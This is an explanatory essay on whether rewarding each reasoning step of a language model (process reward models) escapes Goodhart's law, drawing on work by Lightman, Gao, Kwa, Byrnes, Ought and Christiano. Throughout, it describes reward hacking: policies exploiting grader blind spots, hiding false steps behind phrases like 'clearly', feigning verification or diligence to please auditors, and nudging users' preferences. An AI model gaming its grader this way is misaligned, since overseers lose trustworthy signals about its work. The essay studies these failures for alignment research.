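# Does rewarding each reasoning step remove Goodhart's law or only move it?

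## How step-level rewards work, and what Goodhart's law says about them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve hard math and programming problems by writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Developers can reward a model based only on its final result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, or based on each step. Researchers call the first kind of feedback *outcome supervision* and the second *process supervision*.

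OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) gives a safety argument for rewarding each reasoning step. Outcome supervision may reward reasoning that nobody would approve of if the answer is right, whereas step rewards directly train a model to follow a chain of thought that people endorse. Critics reply that a step's score is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and that proxies tend to fail under heavy optimization, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

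### One problem, scored both ways

A tray holds 4 rows of 6 eggs, and 3 eggs are broken. How many are whole? The answer is 21. Suppose the model in training, called the *policy*, writes three solutions.

| Solution | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 3 = 21 | right | right, right |
| 4 × 6 = 26; 26 − 3 = 21 | right | wrong, wrong |
| 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 3 = 22 | wrong | right, wrong |

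The middle row shows the case for process supervision. Two slips cancel to give the right answer, so the answer check falsely accepts the solution. This also happens in real training data. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, notes that automatic answer checking misgrades such solutions, and that models trained on outcomes regularly reach correct answers by incorrect reasoning. The bottom row shows a different advantage. With step scores, the trainer can see where a solution went wrong, not just that it did.

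Checking an answer against a known solution costs almost nothing. Marking steps requires a *step grader*, which may be a person, a language model prompted for a verdict, or a model trained for the job. This last kind is a *process reward model*, or PRM. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives the standard definition, which in slightly simplified notation reads

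rᵢ = PRM(q, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

where q is the question, sᵢ is the step under judgment and s₁ … sᵢ₋₁ are the steps before it. The score of a step thus depends on the question and on everything up to that step, and on nothing after it. An outcome reward model, by contrast, reads the whole solution and returns one probability that the final answer is right.

When each step is judged in light of earlier ones, a valid step that builds on a mistake is hard to score. If the middle solution had continued "26 − 3 = 23", the subtraction would have been correct but the number still wrong. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling nothing after the first incorrect step, to keep the comparison with outcome supervision fair and labelling costs low.

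PRMs are now widely used. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as central to test-time scaling (spending more computation when the model answers a question) and to credit assignment (tracing a success or failure back to the steps responsible).

### Two meanings of a step score

A score of 0.9 on a step can mean either that the step is probably correct or that a solution that has got this far will probably end in the right answer. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) call process reward models that give the first kind of score correctness-based and those that give the second value-based, and point out that a logically correct step need not raise the chance of a correct answer.

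A step's correctness can differ from its value. In a hard algebra problem, a valid substitution may lead to work that the model never completes, so the step is correct but its value is low. "4 × 6 = 26" is false, but if the model habitually rechecks its multiplication, it may well fix the error, and the step's value is then high. Value also depends on which model finishes the solution, since a stronger model recovers from more bad steps.

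Step rewards can still depend on the final answer. A correctness score does not, but a value score is a forecast of whether that answer will be right. A policy trained on value scores is therefore still rewarded for moving towards right answers, however it gets there.

### Where step labels come from

Training a PRM requires many labelled steps, and the most direct source of labels is people. For the dataset PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of solutions to competition-style mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. The dataset has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team preferred solutions that its current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. Human labels like these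 come closest to what OpenAI meant by reasoning endorsed by humans, but they are expensive.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) does without human labellers. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, a second model, the completer, writes several continuations from the step to a final answer (eight, in the experiments), and a program checks each answer against the known one. If three of the eight are right, the *soft estimate* of the step's quality is 3/8. The *hard estimate* is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard estimates for convenience. A false step therefore counts as good if one continuation in eight happens to recover from it, and a sound step in a difficult problem counts as bad if all eight fail. They acknowledge that their definition introduces some noise,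 but found that it still trains a good PRM.

Labels made in this way measure value, so *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) treats the procedure as training a value model. Each step gets feedback, but all the information in that feedback comes from final answers.

A language model can also judge the steps directly. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had one model check each solution 16 times independently and took the majority verdict on each step. They also marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's verdicts. The majority vote agreed with them on 89% of these steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Letting the model see the correct answer while checking produced slightly worse PRMs. The researchers think the known answer anchors the model, so that it passes flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and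 fails sound steps when the final answer is wrong.

Whatever the source of the labels, a PRM's score measures good reasoning only indirectly, because the labels approximate what the trainer wants and the PRM approximates the labels.

### Choosing among solutions, and training on the score

The gentler way to use a PRM is *best-of-N selection*, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Because the PRM scores individual steps, an *aggregation rule* has to combine the step scores into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities, Wang and colleagues take the lowest one, and the choice of rule creates loopholes of its own.

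*Reinforcement learning* (RL) changes the policy itself. The policy writes solutions, the grader scores them, and an update makes high-reward outputs more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. In Wang and colleagues' version, the policy receives a reward at the end of each step instead of once at the end of the solution.

Much of the evidence for PRMs comes from using them to select among solutions, where they have tended to beat outcome reward models on hard mathematics. Liu and colleagues judge the advantage to be less clear in RL. OpenAI's announcement attributed its result to "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", but Lightman and colleagues state that they did not try to improve the solution-writing model with RL. They used process supervision to train the reward model, which then picked among solutions from a fixed generator.

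The difference matters because the two uses exert different amounts of *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard they search for high scores. Best-of-N can only find solutions that the starting policy already writes occasionally. If a trick appears in one solution out of a million, a search through 256 candidates will almost never find it. RL can reach it gradually, since each update makes slightly trickier solutions common enough for the next round to reinforce.

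Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far each method moves a policy from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 at N = 1,000 and only about 10 at N = 60,000. Under RL, it grows roughly with the square of the number of updates unless a penalty limits it.

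The same experiments show what the pressure does. Human judgment is too costly to collect at every stage, so Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model stand in for it, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and then optimized against the proxies. Their models scored whole responses to general instructions, not steps of reasoning. As optimization went on, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score under best-of-N followed

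R(d) = d(α − βd)

and under RL it followed d(α − β log d). Here α governs the early gain and β the rate at which the gain erodes. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, and past that point further search does harm. Larger proxy models and more training data moved the curves in the right direction without removing the turn.

When Gao and colleagues compared RL with best-of-n sampling at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike than when they compared them by KL divergence, and RL peaked at a higher gold score. They warn that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because each diverges from the initial policy so differently as it optimizes. Their results therefore don't show that RL makes a proxy unreliable faster. RL differs in how far it can move from the initial policy.

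### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In a 1975 remark about British monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Central banks had been targeting the measures of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. Those relationships broke down worst for the measures the banks had chosen, according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account reposted on a blog and apparently written by Goodhart. The account describes his remark as a "humorous, throwaway line". Most people now know the law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

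Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens. Applied to step grading, they look like this:

- *Regressional*: the score is quality plus error, so the top-scoring solution is partly the one on which the grader erred most generously.
- *Extremal*: high scores lie among solutions unlike any the grader saw in training, say with steps ten times as long, and there the old link between score and quality no longer holds.
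- *Causal*: careful solvers often write "let me verify this", so the grader has come to favour the phrase, and a policy that adds the phrase without verifying anything raises its score alone.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with goals of its own works on the measure, as when a policy words a false step so that the grader will miss the error.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional kind unavoidable, since no inexact measure escapes it, but it is also the mildest. Gao and colleagues give the arithmetic. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and average zero, the expected quality of a solution with score x is

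x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the variance of the error is a third of the variance of the quality, a solution that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 3 points better than average. The score overstates the improvement, but higher-scoring solutions are still better on average, however far the search goes. If the gold score starts to fall, the explanation must therefore be either errors that do not fit these assumptions or one of the other three kinds of Goodhart failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply and with little warning as optimization increases.

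The four kinds also map onto the two uses of a PRM. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so both can occur in best-of-N. Causal effects need an intervention on whatever produces the score, and RL is such an intervention. Adversarial effects can occur without a scheming policy, since Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which the reward itself supplies the motive. Their example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. RL against a step grader similarly rewards the policy for writing steps that the grader scores highly. Best-of-N gives the policy no such reward, though it could still suffer from a policy that had learned in earlier training to write for a grader.

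The resulting behaviour, in which the policy gets a high reward by doing something the designer did not want, is called *reward hacking*. It does not require intent, since RL reinforces whatever scored well. Some Goodhart effects do not involve reward hacking. For example, a best-of-N search can lose quality by picking an answer whose score is too high by chance.

A policy trained on an outcome reward can hack it by guessing the answer and writing steps that played no part in reaching it, while a policy trained on a PRM can exploit the PRM's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026), citing earlier experiments, warns that policies trained directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic artifacts in the reward model without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reverses OpenAI's comparison. It argues that where a program can check the final answer against a known one, the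 outcome reward is already hard to game, and a learned step grader reintroduces gaming.

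## The objection: a score for steps is still a score for how they look

A grader marking a reasoning step sees the finished text but not the computation that produced it. Steven Byrnes (2023) bases an objection on this in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. (MONA, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a later name for the scheme he discusses.) His example is an AI system that has to design a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distances. The system alternates between thinking and printing a proposed step. From time to time a human auditor picks a printout and judges how good it looks compared with other possible printouts, and that judgment becomes the training signal. The sequence of printouts looks like a visible process, but each printout is also the outcome of thinking that the auditor cannot see. Byrnes therefore writes that calling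 the method process-based is "almost a shell game", since the trainer still grades outcomes, only smaller and more numerous ones.

Byrnes distinguishes the plan, which is to train on audits of the printouts, from the hope that the printouts describe everything in the system's thinking that matters. Some versions of the idea depend on that hope more than others. For Holden Karnofsky, the advocate to whom Byrnes is replying, a system could brainstorm unseen for five hours, cut off from the outside world, and then propose a single email, all as one supervised step. Ought, a research organization whose earlier post Karnofsky cites, wants short steps that make sense on their own and as little hidden computation as possible. A language model that works through an algebra problem line by line is closer to Ought's version. Hidden computation also matters less in algebra, because a proof's validity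 doesn't depend on how the model found it. It matters more for an email to a supplier, because the real reason for sending the email may never appear in the printout.

Byrnes says that we are training the AI to print steps that look better to humans than they are. Careful audits make the effect smaller, but he expects some of it to remain. He largely agrees with Karnofsky, though, that this particular fault is not the kind that ends in catastrophe.

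Ought had raised the same worry about outcomes. Long-term goals are hard to specify, so trainers fall back on proxies that "don't fully distinguish 'things seem good' from 'things are good'", and a capable enough system will end up optimizing how things seem. Ought's own example suggests that the worry also applies to training on process. An AI business adviser trained on outcomes learns to choose actions that look good in hindsight, while one trained on process imitates "actions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight". The supervisor no longer has to wait for the returns, and the adviser no longer gains by faking them, but the training target is still what looks good to someone. Ought has other reasons for preferring process, such as being able to say what each part of a system is for. Those reasons may well be sound, but a supervisor can still approve a bad decision.

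### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the objection runs like this:

1. A grader computes a step's score from text.
2. Somewhere, what the grader approves and what is sound come apart.
3. Training is a search for approval, so it finds those places.
4. Grading by step makes those places neither rarer nor harder to find.

The conclusion is that step rewards move Goodhart's law to a new place and do nothing to weaken it.

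Premise 1 is close to a definition, since a PRM reads only the question and the steps so far. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses f for the PRM's estimate of the probability that this text contains a logical error, and y for the truth, which is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The policy's reward depends only on f. A human grader also has only the text to judge from.

In these terms, premise 2 holds if there is at least one text for which f is low and y is 1. Such text exists for today's graders. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) compared rewards from two PRMs and a plain outcome check with independent annotations of each step, which human raters made with the help of arithmetic checkers and code execution. The rewards tracked the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. Right answers reached by bad reasoning received about as much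 reward as good solutions, while near misses received about as little as thoroughly bad solutions.

Labels are one source of the problem. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatically generated step labels can be worse than the judgments of language models or human annotators, although filtering for consensus makes them more reliable. Human labels can also differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments left out this difference and measured only the gap between a proxy and its labels. As an example of the difference, they cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to only appear to grasp a ball.

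Some steps also contain claims that no reader could check from the text. In one of Byrnes's examples, the lidar system says it is unsure how to calculate the legal limit for certain laser pulses and proposes buying the official safety standard for $225. The request may be sensible, or the system may already have the answer and have learned that auditors like to see this sort of diligence. An auditor can ask whether she would be unsure herself, but that is only a proxy for whether the system is. Auditors can also reject good steps. Expert commentators found some moves by the Go program AlphaGo so odd that they said their teachers would have punished them for playing the same way. An auditor who had scored those moves one at a time would have trained AlphaGo not to play them.

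Premise 2 has exceptions. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the mathematics of imperfect measures, gives formal proofs, which a program can check efficiently, as a case where very good work may be easier to evaluate than ordinary work. If every step were a line in such a proof, f and y would agree on whether the proof is valid. Most of the reasoning people want from a language model is not in that form.

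Premise 3 is a claim about how well training searches. Work by Skalse and colleagues (2022), summarized in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), gives a theoretical reason to believe it. A proxy is unhackable if no change to the policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues showed that, trivial cases aside, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward does. So almost any disagreement between a grader and the truth allows some change to the policy that raises the score while making the work worse. The theorem does not imply that training will make that change.

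Experiments on trained policies are needed to show how readily a policy finds a grader's weak spots. Early evidence did not suggest that more capable policies find them faster. When Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward models, the gap between proxy score and gold score was almost the same for both. But they tested only these two sizes, and they thought neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a grader on purpose. They warn that their laws may break down for systems that are.

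Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny, so the argument depends on premises 3 and 4. If premise 3 fails, the grader has flaws that never show up in the policy's behaviour. If premise 4 fails, the argument still shows that pressure to look good remains when rewards move from answers to steps, but not that the pressure is as great as before. The claim that step rewards *only move* Goodhart's law therefore depends on premise 4, though the weaker claim that they don't fully remove it does not. Premise 4 is also by far the hardest of the four to establish.

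The best argument for the objection is that an auditor may know too little to judge a step. Byrnes imagines a system in the middle of designing an airplane that proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but to know that, the auditor would need to understand the design so far and a good deal of aerospace engineering and metallurgy. Confirming that the proposal is reasonable is not enough. The system is rewarded only for passing the audit, not for the project's success, so the audit must be able to pick this proposal out of 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar ones as the only one that moves the project forward. Byrnes concludes that a reliable audit would take almost as much work as redoing the project. If he is right, splitting the work into steps gives the auditor less to read at a time but does not make her any better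 at telling a good step from a plausible one.

Second, a policy can learn where to put its mistakes. Suppose a grader misses 5% of false steps on average, but 40% of false steps that begin with "clearly". The 5% average describes the steps the policy wrote before it was trained against the grader. If training shifts its errors into steps that begin with "clearly", the grader will miss 40% of them. A long solution has many steps where this can happen. And if *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* is right that program-checked answers are already hard to game, premise 4 is too favorable to step grading.

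These points apply more to some kinds of work than to others. The bolt supplier is hard to judge because the relevant facts are not on the page. In a school algebra problem nearly all of them are, and a grader can check each line using the question and the lines before it. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for a long engineering project than for the mathematics on which researchers have mostly tested PRMs.

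### A selection example: moved, reduced or removed

A numerical example shows the difference premise 4 makes. Suppose the true quality of a policy's solutions follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A grader's score is the quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for a grader that marks steps and 1 for a grader that marks only the final answer. These two figures are invented to represent the case in which premise 4 is false and steps are easier to judge. The policy writes 1,000 solutions, and the trainer keeps the one with the highest score.

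The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, by the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The step grader's scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12, so the highest-scoring draw averages about 3.62. Gao and colleagues' formula for normal errors gives quality's share of that score as 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and error makes up the rest. The answer grader's scores have a standard deviation of √2, and quality's share is one half.

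| Expected value for the winner | Step grader | Final-answer grader |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.62 | 4.58 |
| True quality | 2.90 | 2.29 |
| Error | 0.72 | 2.29 |

The table shows that step grading shrinks the problem without removing it. Error still inflates the winner's score, but by less than a third as much as with the answer grader. To find a solution as good as the step grader's winner using the answer grader, the trainer would have to search about 27,000 candidates instead of 1,000. If step grading had removed the problem, error would add nothing to the winner's score, and the winner's quality would be 3.24, the expected best of 1,000 tries. If step grading had only moved the problem, the step grader would be as error-prone as the answer grader. Both columns would then show 2.29 for quality and 2.29 for error, with the step grader's error now in the steps.

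The step grader keeps this advantage when the search covers more candidates, but some error remains. With a million candidates, its top-scoring candidate has an expected quality of 4.35 and an expected error of 1.09, while both figures are 3.44 for the answer grader's top-scoring candidate.

The result depends entirely on the two standard deviations. Swapping them would put the answer grader ahead by the same margin, so the example doesn't show whether step grading helps. It does show that a step score can be a proxy that suffers from Goodhart's law and still be the better score to select on.

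The simple model of normal draws has some support. Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion parameters supply the preferences, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them, and optimized against the proxies. The gain in true reward grew roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the trainer allows. The formula fitted the results closely (R² of 97–99%), both for best-of-N selection and for a second method that tilts the policy towards high scores. It is what one would expect from choosing among independent normal draws with the help of noisy comparisons.

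The formula also contains a limit that the table leaves out. Because a grader can learn only so much from its labels, optimizing further once K passes log M brings no more gain and risks a loss. More labels raise the limit, but slowly. If the law also held for step labels, using PRM800K's 800,000 step labels instead of one label for each of its 75,000 solutions would raise the attainable gain by only about 10%. This is an extrapolation, because Aouad and colleagues studied comparisons between whole responses, but it is a reason to doubt that having many step labels helps much against heavy optimization.

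### When the grader's errors have heavy tails

In the example, quality kept rising however far the search went, but that depends on the shape of the error distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for other shapes, extreme selection yields almost no true quality.

The shape of the error distribution matters because it determines how quickly larger errors become rarer. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are more than 5 above it. A very high score is therefore most likely to come from a fair amount of error combined with a fair amount of quality. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Large errors are still rare, but each further unit of error reduces the probability by a smaller factor than the one before.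 A very high score is then most likely to come from a single enormous mistake by the grader on a solution of ordinary quality.

Suppose quality is still normally distributed, but the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. (This grader overrates every solution by at least 1, but that minimum doesn't affect the ranking.) A score above 10 could come from extraordinary quality, with odds worse than one in a billion billion, or from an error of about 10, with odds of about one in a thousand. Almost every score above 10 is therefore due to error. As the threshold goes up, average quality rises at first, and is about 1.3 for solutions that score above 3. It then falls to 0.3 for scores above 10 and 0.03 for scores above 100, which is hardly better than picking a solution at random.

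The theorem of Kwa and colleagues states the general case. Let V be true quality and X an independent error. If X has a tail slightly heavier than the definition above requires, and if the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, then

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

In words, the expected quality of solutions that pass the threshold returns to the average for all solutions. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They also prove that if the tail of the error is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound. The normal example belongs to this second case.

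In reinforcement learning, trainers often penalize the policy for its KL divergence from its starting point, in the hope that the score remains reliable nearby. This safeguard can fail when the grader's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a policy writes as it always did 99 times out of 100, and once in 100 times produces a text to which the grader mistakenly gives a reward of 1,000. Its average reward rises by about 10. With heavy-tailed errors, such texts were not extremely rare under the original policy, so the divergence is small. If the mistaken rewards become larger and less frequent, the average reward can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist in a setting that matches text generation, though they think training would more likely end up somewhere else.

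The theorem implies that a step grader's typical accuracy doesn't determine how well it works under extreme selection. A step grader may make smaller errors than an answer grader on 99.9% of what it grades and still have a heavier tail of errors. It would then be the better grader under light selection, as in the table, but the worse one under extreme selection, where only the largest errors matter. A benchmark that reports the percentage of steps a PRM marks correctly is weak evidence of how large those errors are.

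The available evidence suggests that real reward models do not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a chat model were approximately normal, and the only test with an unclear result used random tokens instead of real text. The researchers also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.026, and because the string was so improbable, this would cause a larger divergence than selecting the best of 60,000 samples. However, both models score whole responses, not steps, and a stronger search might find worse cases.

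If the errors are light-tailed, something else has to explain why the gold score fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent. They describe a grader that is exact on very good and very bad work, but whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 on middling work, where quality lies between −1 and 1. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling work that it has overrated, and the expected quality of the top-scoring work stays below 1 however far the search goes. Something similar could happen with reasoning steps if a grader marked clean derivations and obvious blunders accurately but had trouble with fluent, slightly wrong steps.

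A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the post that led to the theorem, objected more broadly to the independence assumption. The reviewer argued that proxies usually fail because they behave differently in unfamiliar situations, and that a cleverly manipulative proposal would not fool its judge the way random noise would. This criticism limits what the theorem can predict about any actual grader, but it doesn't make the grader more reliable, because training can exploit errors that depend on what the policy writes more easily than random errors.

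Process reward models have one protection because they score each step with a probability. Neither the score nor its error can exceed 1, and a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense. The bound helps less when a sound step and a false one both score 0.99, because training then rewards both equally. It also limits only the score of each step, so if a policy's reward is the sum of its step scores, the policy can raise the total past any bound by writing more steps.

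## The replies: why steps may be harder to game than answers

Defenders of process supervision answer the objection in four ways, each aimed at a different part of the argument.

| Reply | What it disputes |
|---|---|
| A small step leaves less room to hide an error, and a lucky answer cannot rescue it | Premise 4, that a grader's blind spots are as common and as easy to find in steps as in answers |
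| If no reward flows back from results, there is no outcome measure to game | Part of premise 3, that training finds the blind spots |
| A program can check some steps exactly | Premise 2, that approval and soundness come apart somewhere, but only for those steps |
| Flaws in visible steps are easier to police | None of the premises, only the idea that moving the problem gains nothing |

### Small steps that show their grounds

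*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an error that checking only the final answer would miss. The task is to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained with rewards for final answers correctly worked out six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and gave the right answer, 12. The researchers picked this as an especially bad case. A step grader would reject that line regardless of the final answer.

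Some invented numbers show how this could defeat premise 4. Suppose a bad solution needs three false steps to arrive at the right answer. An answer check accepts it every time. Suppose also that a step grader misses 5% of false steps, that its misses are independent, and that it rejects any solution in which it catches a false step. It then accepts the bad solution once in 8,000 times. Training can erode this advantage. If the policy learns to begin all three steps with "clearly", and the grader misses 40% of false steps that begin that way, the grader accepts about 6% of such solutions, which is still far fewer than the answer check accepts. But the answer check does better on solutions that end in a wrong answer, because it has the answer key and rejects all of them, while the step grader accepts some. Premise 4 is therefore false only if step grading closes a bigger loophole than it opens.

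Lightman and colleagues also told the labellers of PRM800K to accept a step only if it was correct, reasonable in context and free of computations that were hard to verify. Under these rules, a step that jumps to a true result through a calculation too long to follow counts as bad. Training on such labels should favor steps that show their justification. The rule is less useful for work like Byrnes's email to the bolt supplier, where a step can't show its justification.

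Lightman and colleagues believe that process supervision works well mainly because it makes credit assignment easier. On a hard problem, most of a model's attempts contain an error, so labeling one more attempt as a failure gives a reward model little information. If 19 in 20 attempts fail, that label carries about 0.07 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Identifying which of ten steps went wrong first can add as much as 3.3 bits. A reward model trained only on answers has to infer where the error is, and it may learn to detect some feature that merely accompanies errors. A policy could then exploit that feature.

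Answers are not always easier to judge than steps. A program can check the answers to most problems in the dataset that Lightman and colleagues used, but they expect this not to hold in more complex domains. Without an answer key, a person can decide whether a solution is right only by looking for a mistake in it, and marking the first mistake then takes almost no extra work.

But the labellers in both studies had help. PRM800K's labellers could see the correct final answer, because it sometimes cleared up their misunderstandings, and Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a full reference solution. These labels show what people can do when they already know the answer, which someone grading an open problem does not. Process supervision also needs people who understand the work. Uesato and colleagues point out that a trainer can optimize a computer chip's layout for power consumption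 and area without knowing how to design a chip, but needs detailed expertise to judge each design decision.

This reply would gain support if graders of equal skill, with equal time and no answer key, accepted fewer false steps than false solutions. Since the objection concerns trained policies, the advantage would also have to last after a policy had trained against the grader for a long time. If false acceptances increase during such training until step grading is no better than answer grading, premise 4 stands.

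### No outcome left to game

People often trust work before they see its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Stuhlmüller and Byun use this example in their 2022 post for Ought, and they want AI systems to earn trust in the same way. A supervisor would judge whether each step is the right thing to do before its outcome is known, and the outcome would not affect the reward.

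Uesato and colleagues explain what this changes. Imagine an assistant that talks to the same user every day. If training optimizes the user's total satisfaction, the assistant may learn to nudge the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Let rₜ be the user's rating on day t. Training on a month's results credits what the assistant does on day 1 with

r₁ + r₂ + … + r₃₀

while process supervision credits it with r₁ alone, the rating of that action. Suppose the nudge seems slightly odd, which costs 1 point on the first day, but adds half a point on each of the 29 days that follow. Under outcome supervision it gains 13.5 points, and training reinforces it. Under process supervision it loses 1 point, and training discourages it.

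Process supervision stops training from rewarding the nudge for its later effects, but, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, it does not rule out the nudge itself. A trainer who keeps the outcome measure could instead penalize any tampering that someone notices, but a gradual change in a user's preferences is hard to notice.

Stuhlmüller and Byun call the result "safety by construction", meaning safety that comes from how a system is built. People understand the role of each part and have reasons to think the part fulfils it. For instance, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, such a system would look up studies and ask whether each one had a similar population, a randomized trial and a low risk of bias. A person could check each answer separately. Under that heading, Stuhlmüller and Byun write more cautiously that with such a system "we may be able to avoid" the gaming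 of outcome measures.

Stuhlmüller and Byun's claim relies on limiting hidden computation. They think a model is most dangerous when it can hide extensive knowledge from its supervisors, on the scale of a new branch of science, and that this is less likely when it has little hidden computation or memory. Karnofsky's version allows hours of unseen thinking before a step, so it loses much of this protection.

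Removing outcomes weakens premise 3 without refuting it. Training can no longer find schemes that succeed later, but it can still optimize each step for approval. Stuhlmüller and Byun allow for a stronger version, in which the system learns subtasks by copying human demonstrations. Copying doesn't push up a score, so it puts much less pressure on any grader's weak spots. But their proposal also allows feedback on the subtasks, and optimizing against that feedback brings the pressure back.

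Outcomes can also influence process-based systems in hidden ways, even without a value-based PRM. Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM on human judgments of steps, but initialized it with the parameters of a model trained on final answers. Stuhlmüller and Byun also describe a version of their business adviser that proposes several actions that all look good in foresight, then lets a black-box predictor of long-term returns choose among them. This selects for actions whose returns the predictor overestimates.

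Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that there is strong pressure to train on outcomes. A developer can almost always improve a system's score on a single measure by training all its parts together on that measure, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, which end-to-end training replaced. Stuhlmüller and Byun say that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training adjusts every layer to improve the whole network's performance. They also imagine a process-based system that rejects any change that would blur its parts' roles, but they concede that this would offer narrower protection. In the comments on Ought's post, one reader asked why a system's maintainers would build in such a rule when they would be under pressure to optimize for results. Another answered that a system tuned only on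 results may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions, which its maintainers would want to avoid for their own sake.

### Approval-directed agents

Stuhlmüller and Byun give most of the credit for any new ideas in their post to Jonathan Uesato and to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano had set out a closely related proposal in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. In it, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no other goal. Hugh therefore only has to say which of the available actions he prefers, not what a good future looks like.

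One of Christiano's examples shows why Hugh has to rate in foresight. Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever choice is actually best and 0 to the other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the risk. Christiano's main remedy is for Hugh to rate driving across highly only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. Similarly, if a step grader who can see the correct answer marks an unjustified guess as right because it happens to be right, the policy learns to guess.

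Christiano also anticipated the objection that Hugh may give a high rating to an action he doesn't understand, and that an agent that maximizes his approval might find and take such actions. Christiano answers that Arthur's internal decisions could be approval-directed as well. Arthur would then perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it, not because it helps to raise the rating. Hugh would not approve of a search for his own mistakes, so Arthur would not conduct one.

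If such an agent is possible, premise 3 fails outright. But reinforcement learning on step scores doesn't automatically produce one, because each update strengthens whatever earned the score, whether or not the score was deserved. Christiano thought the most important follow-up question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behavior inside it.

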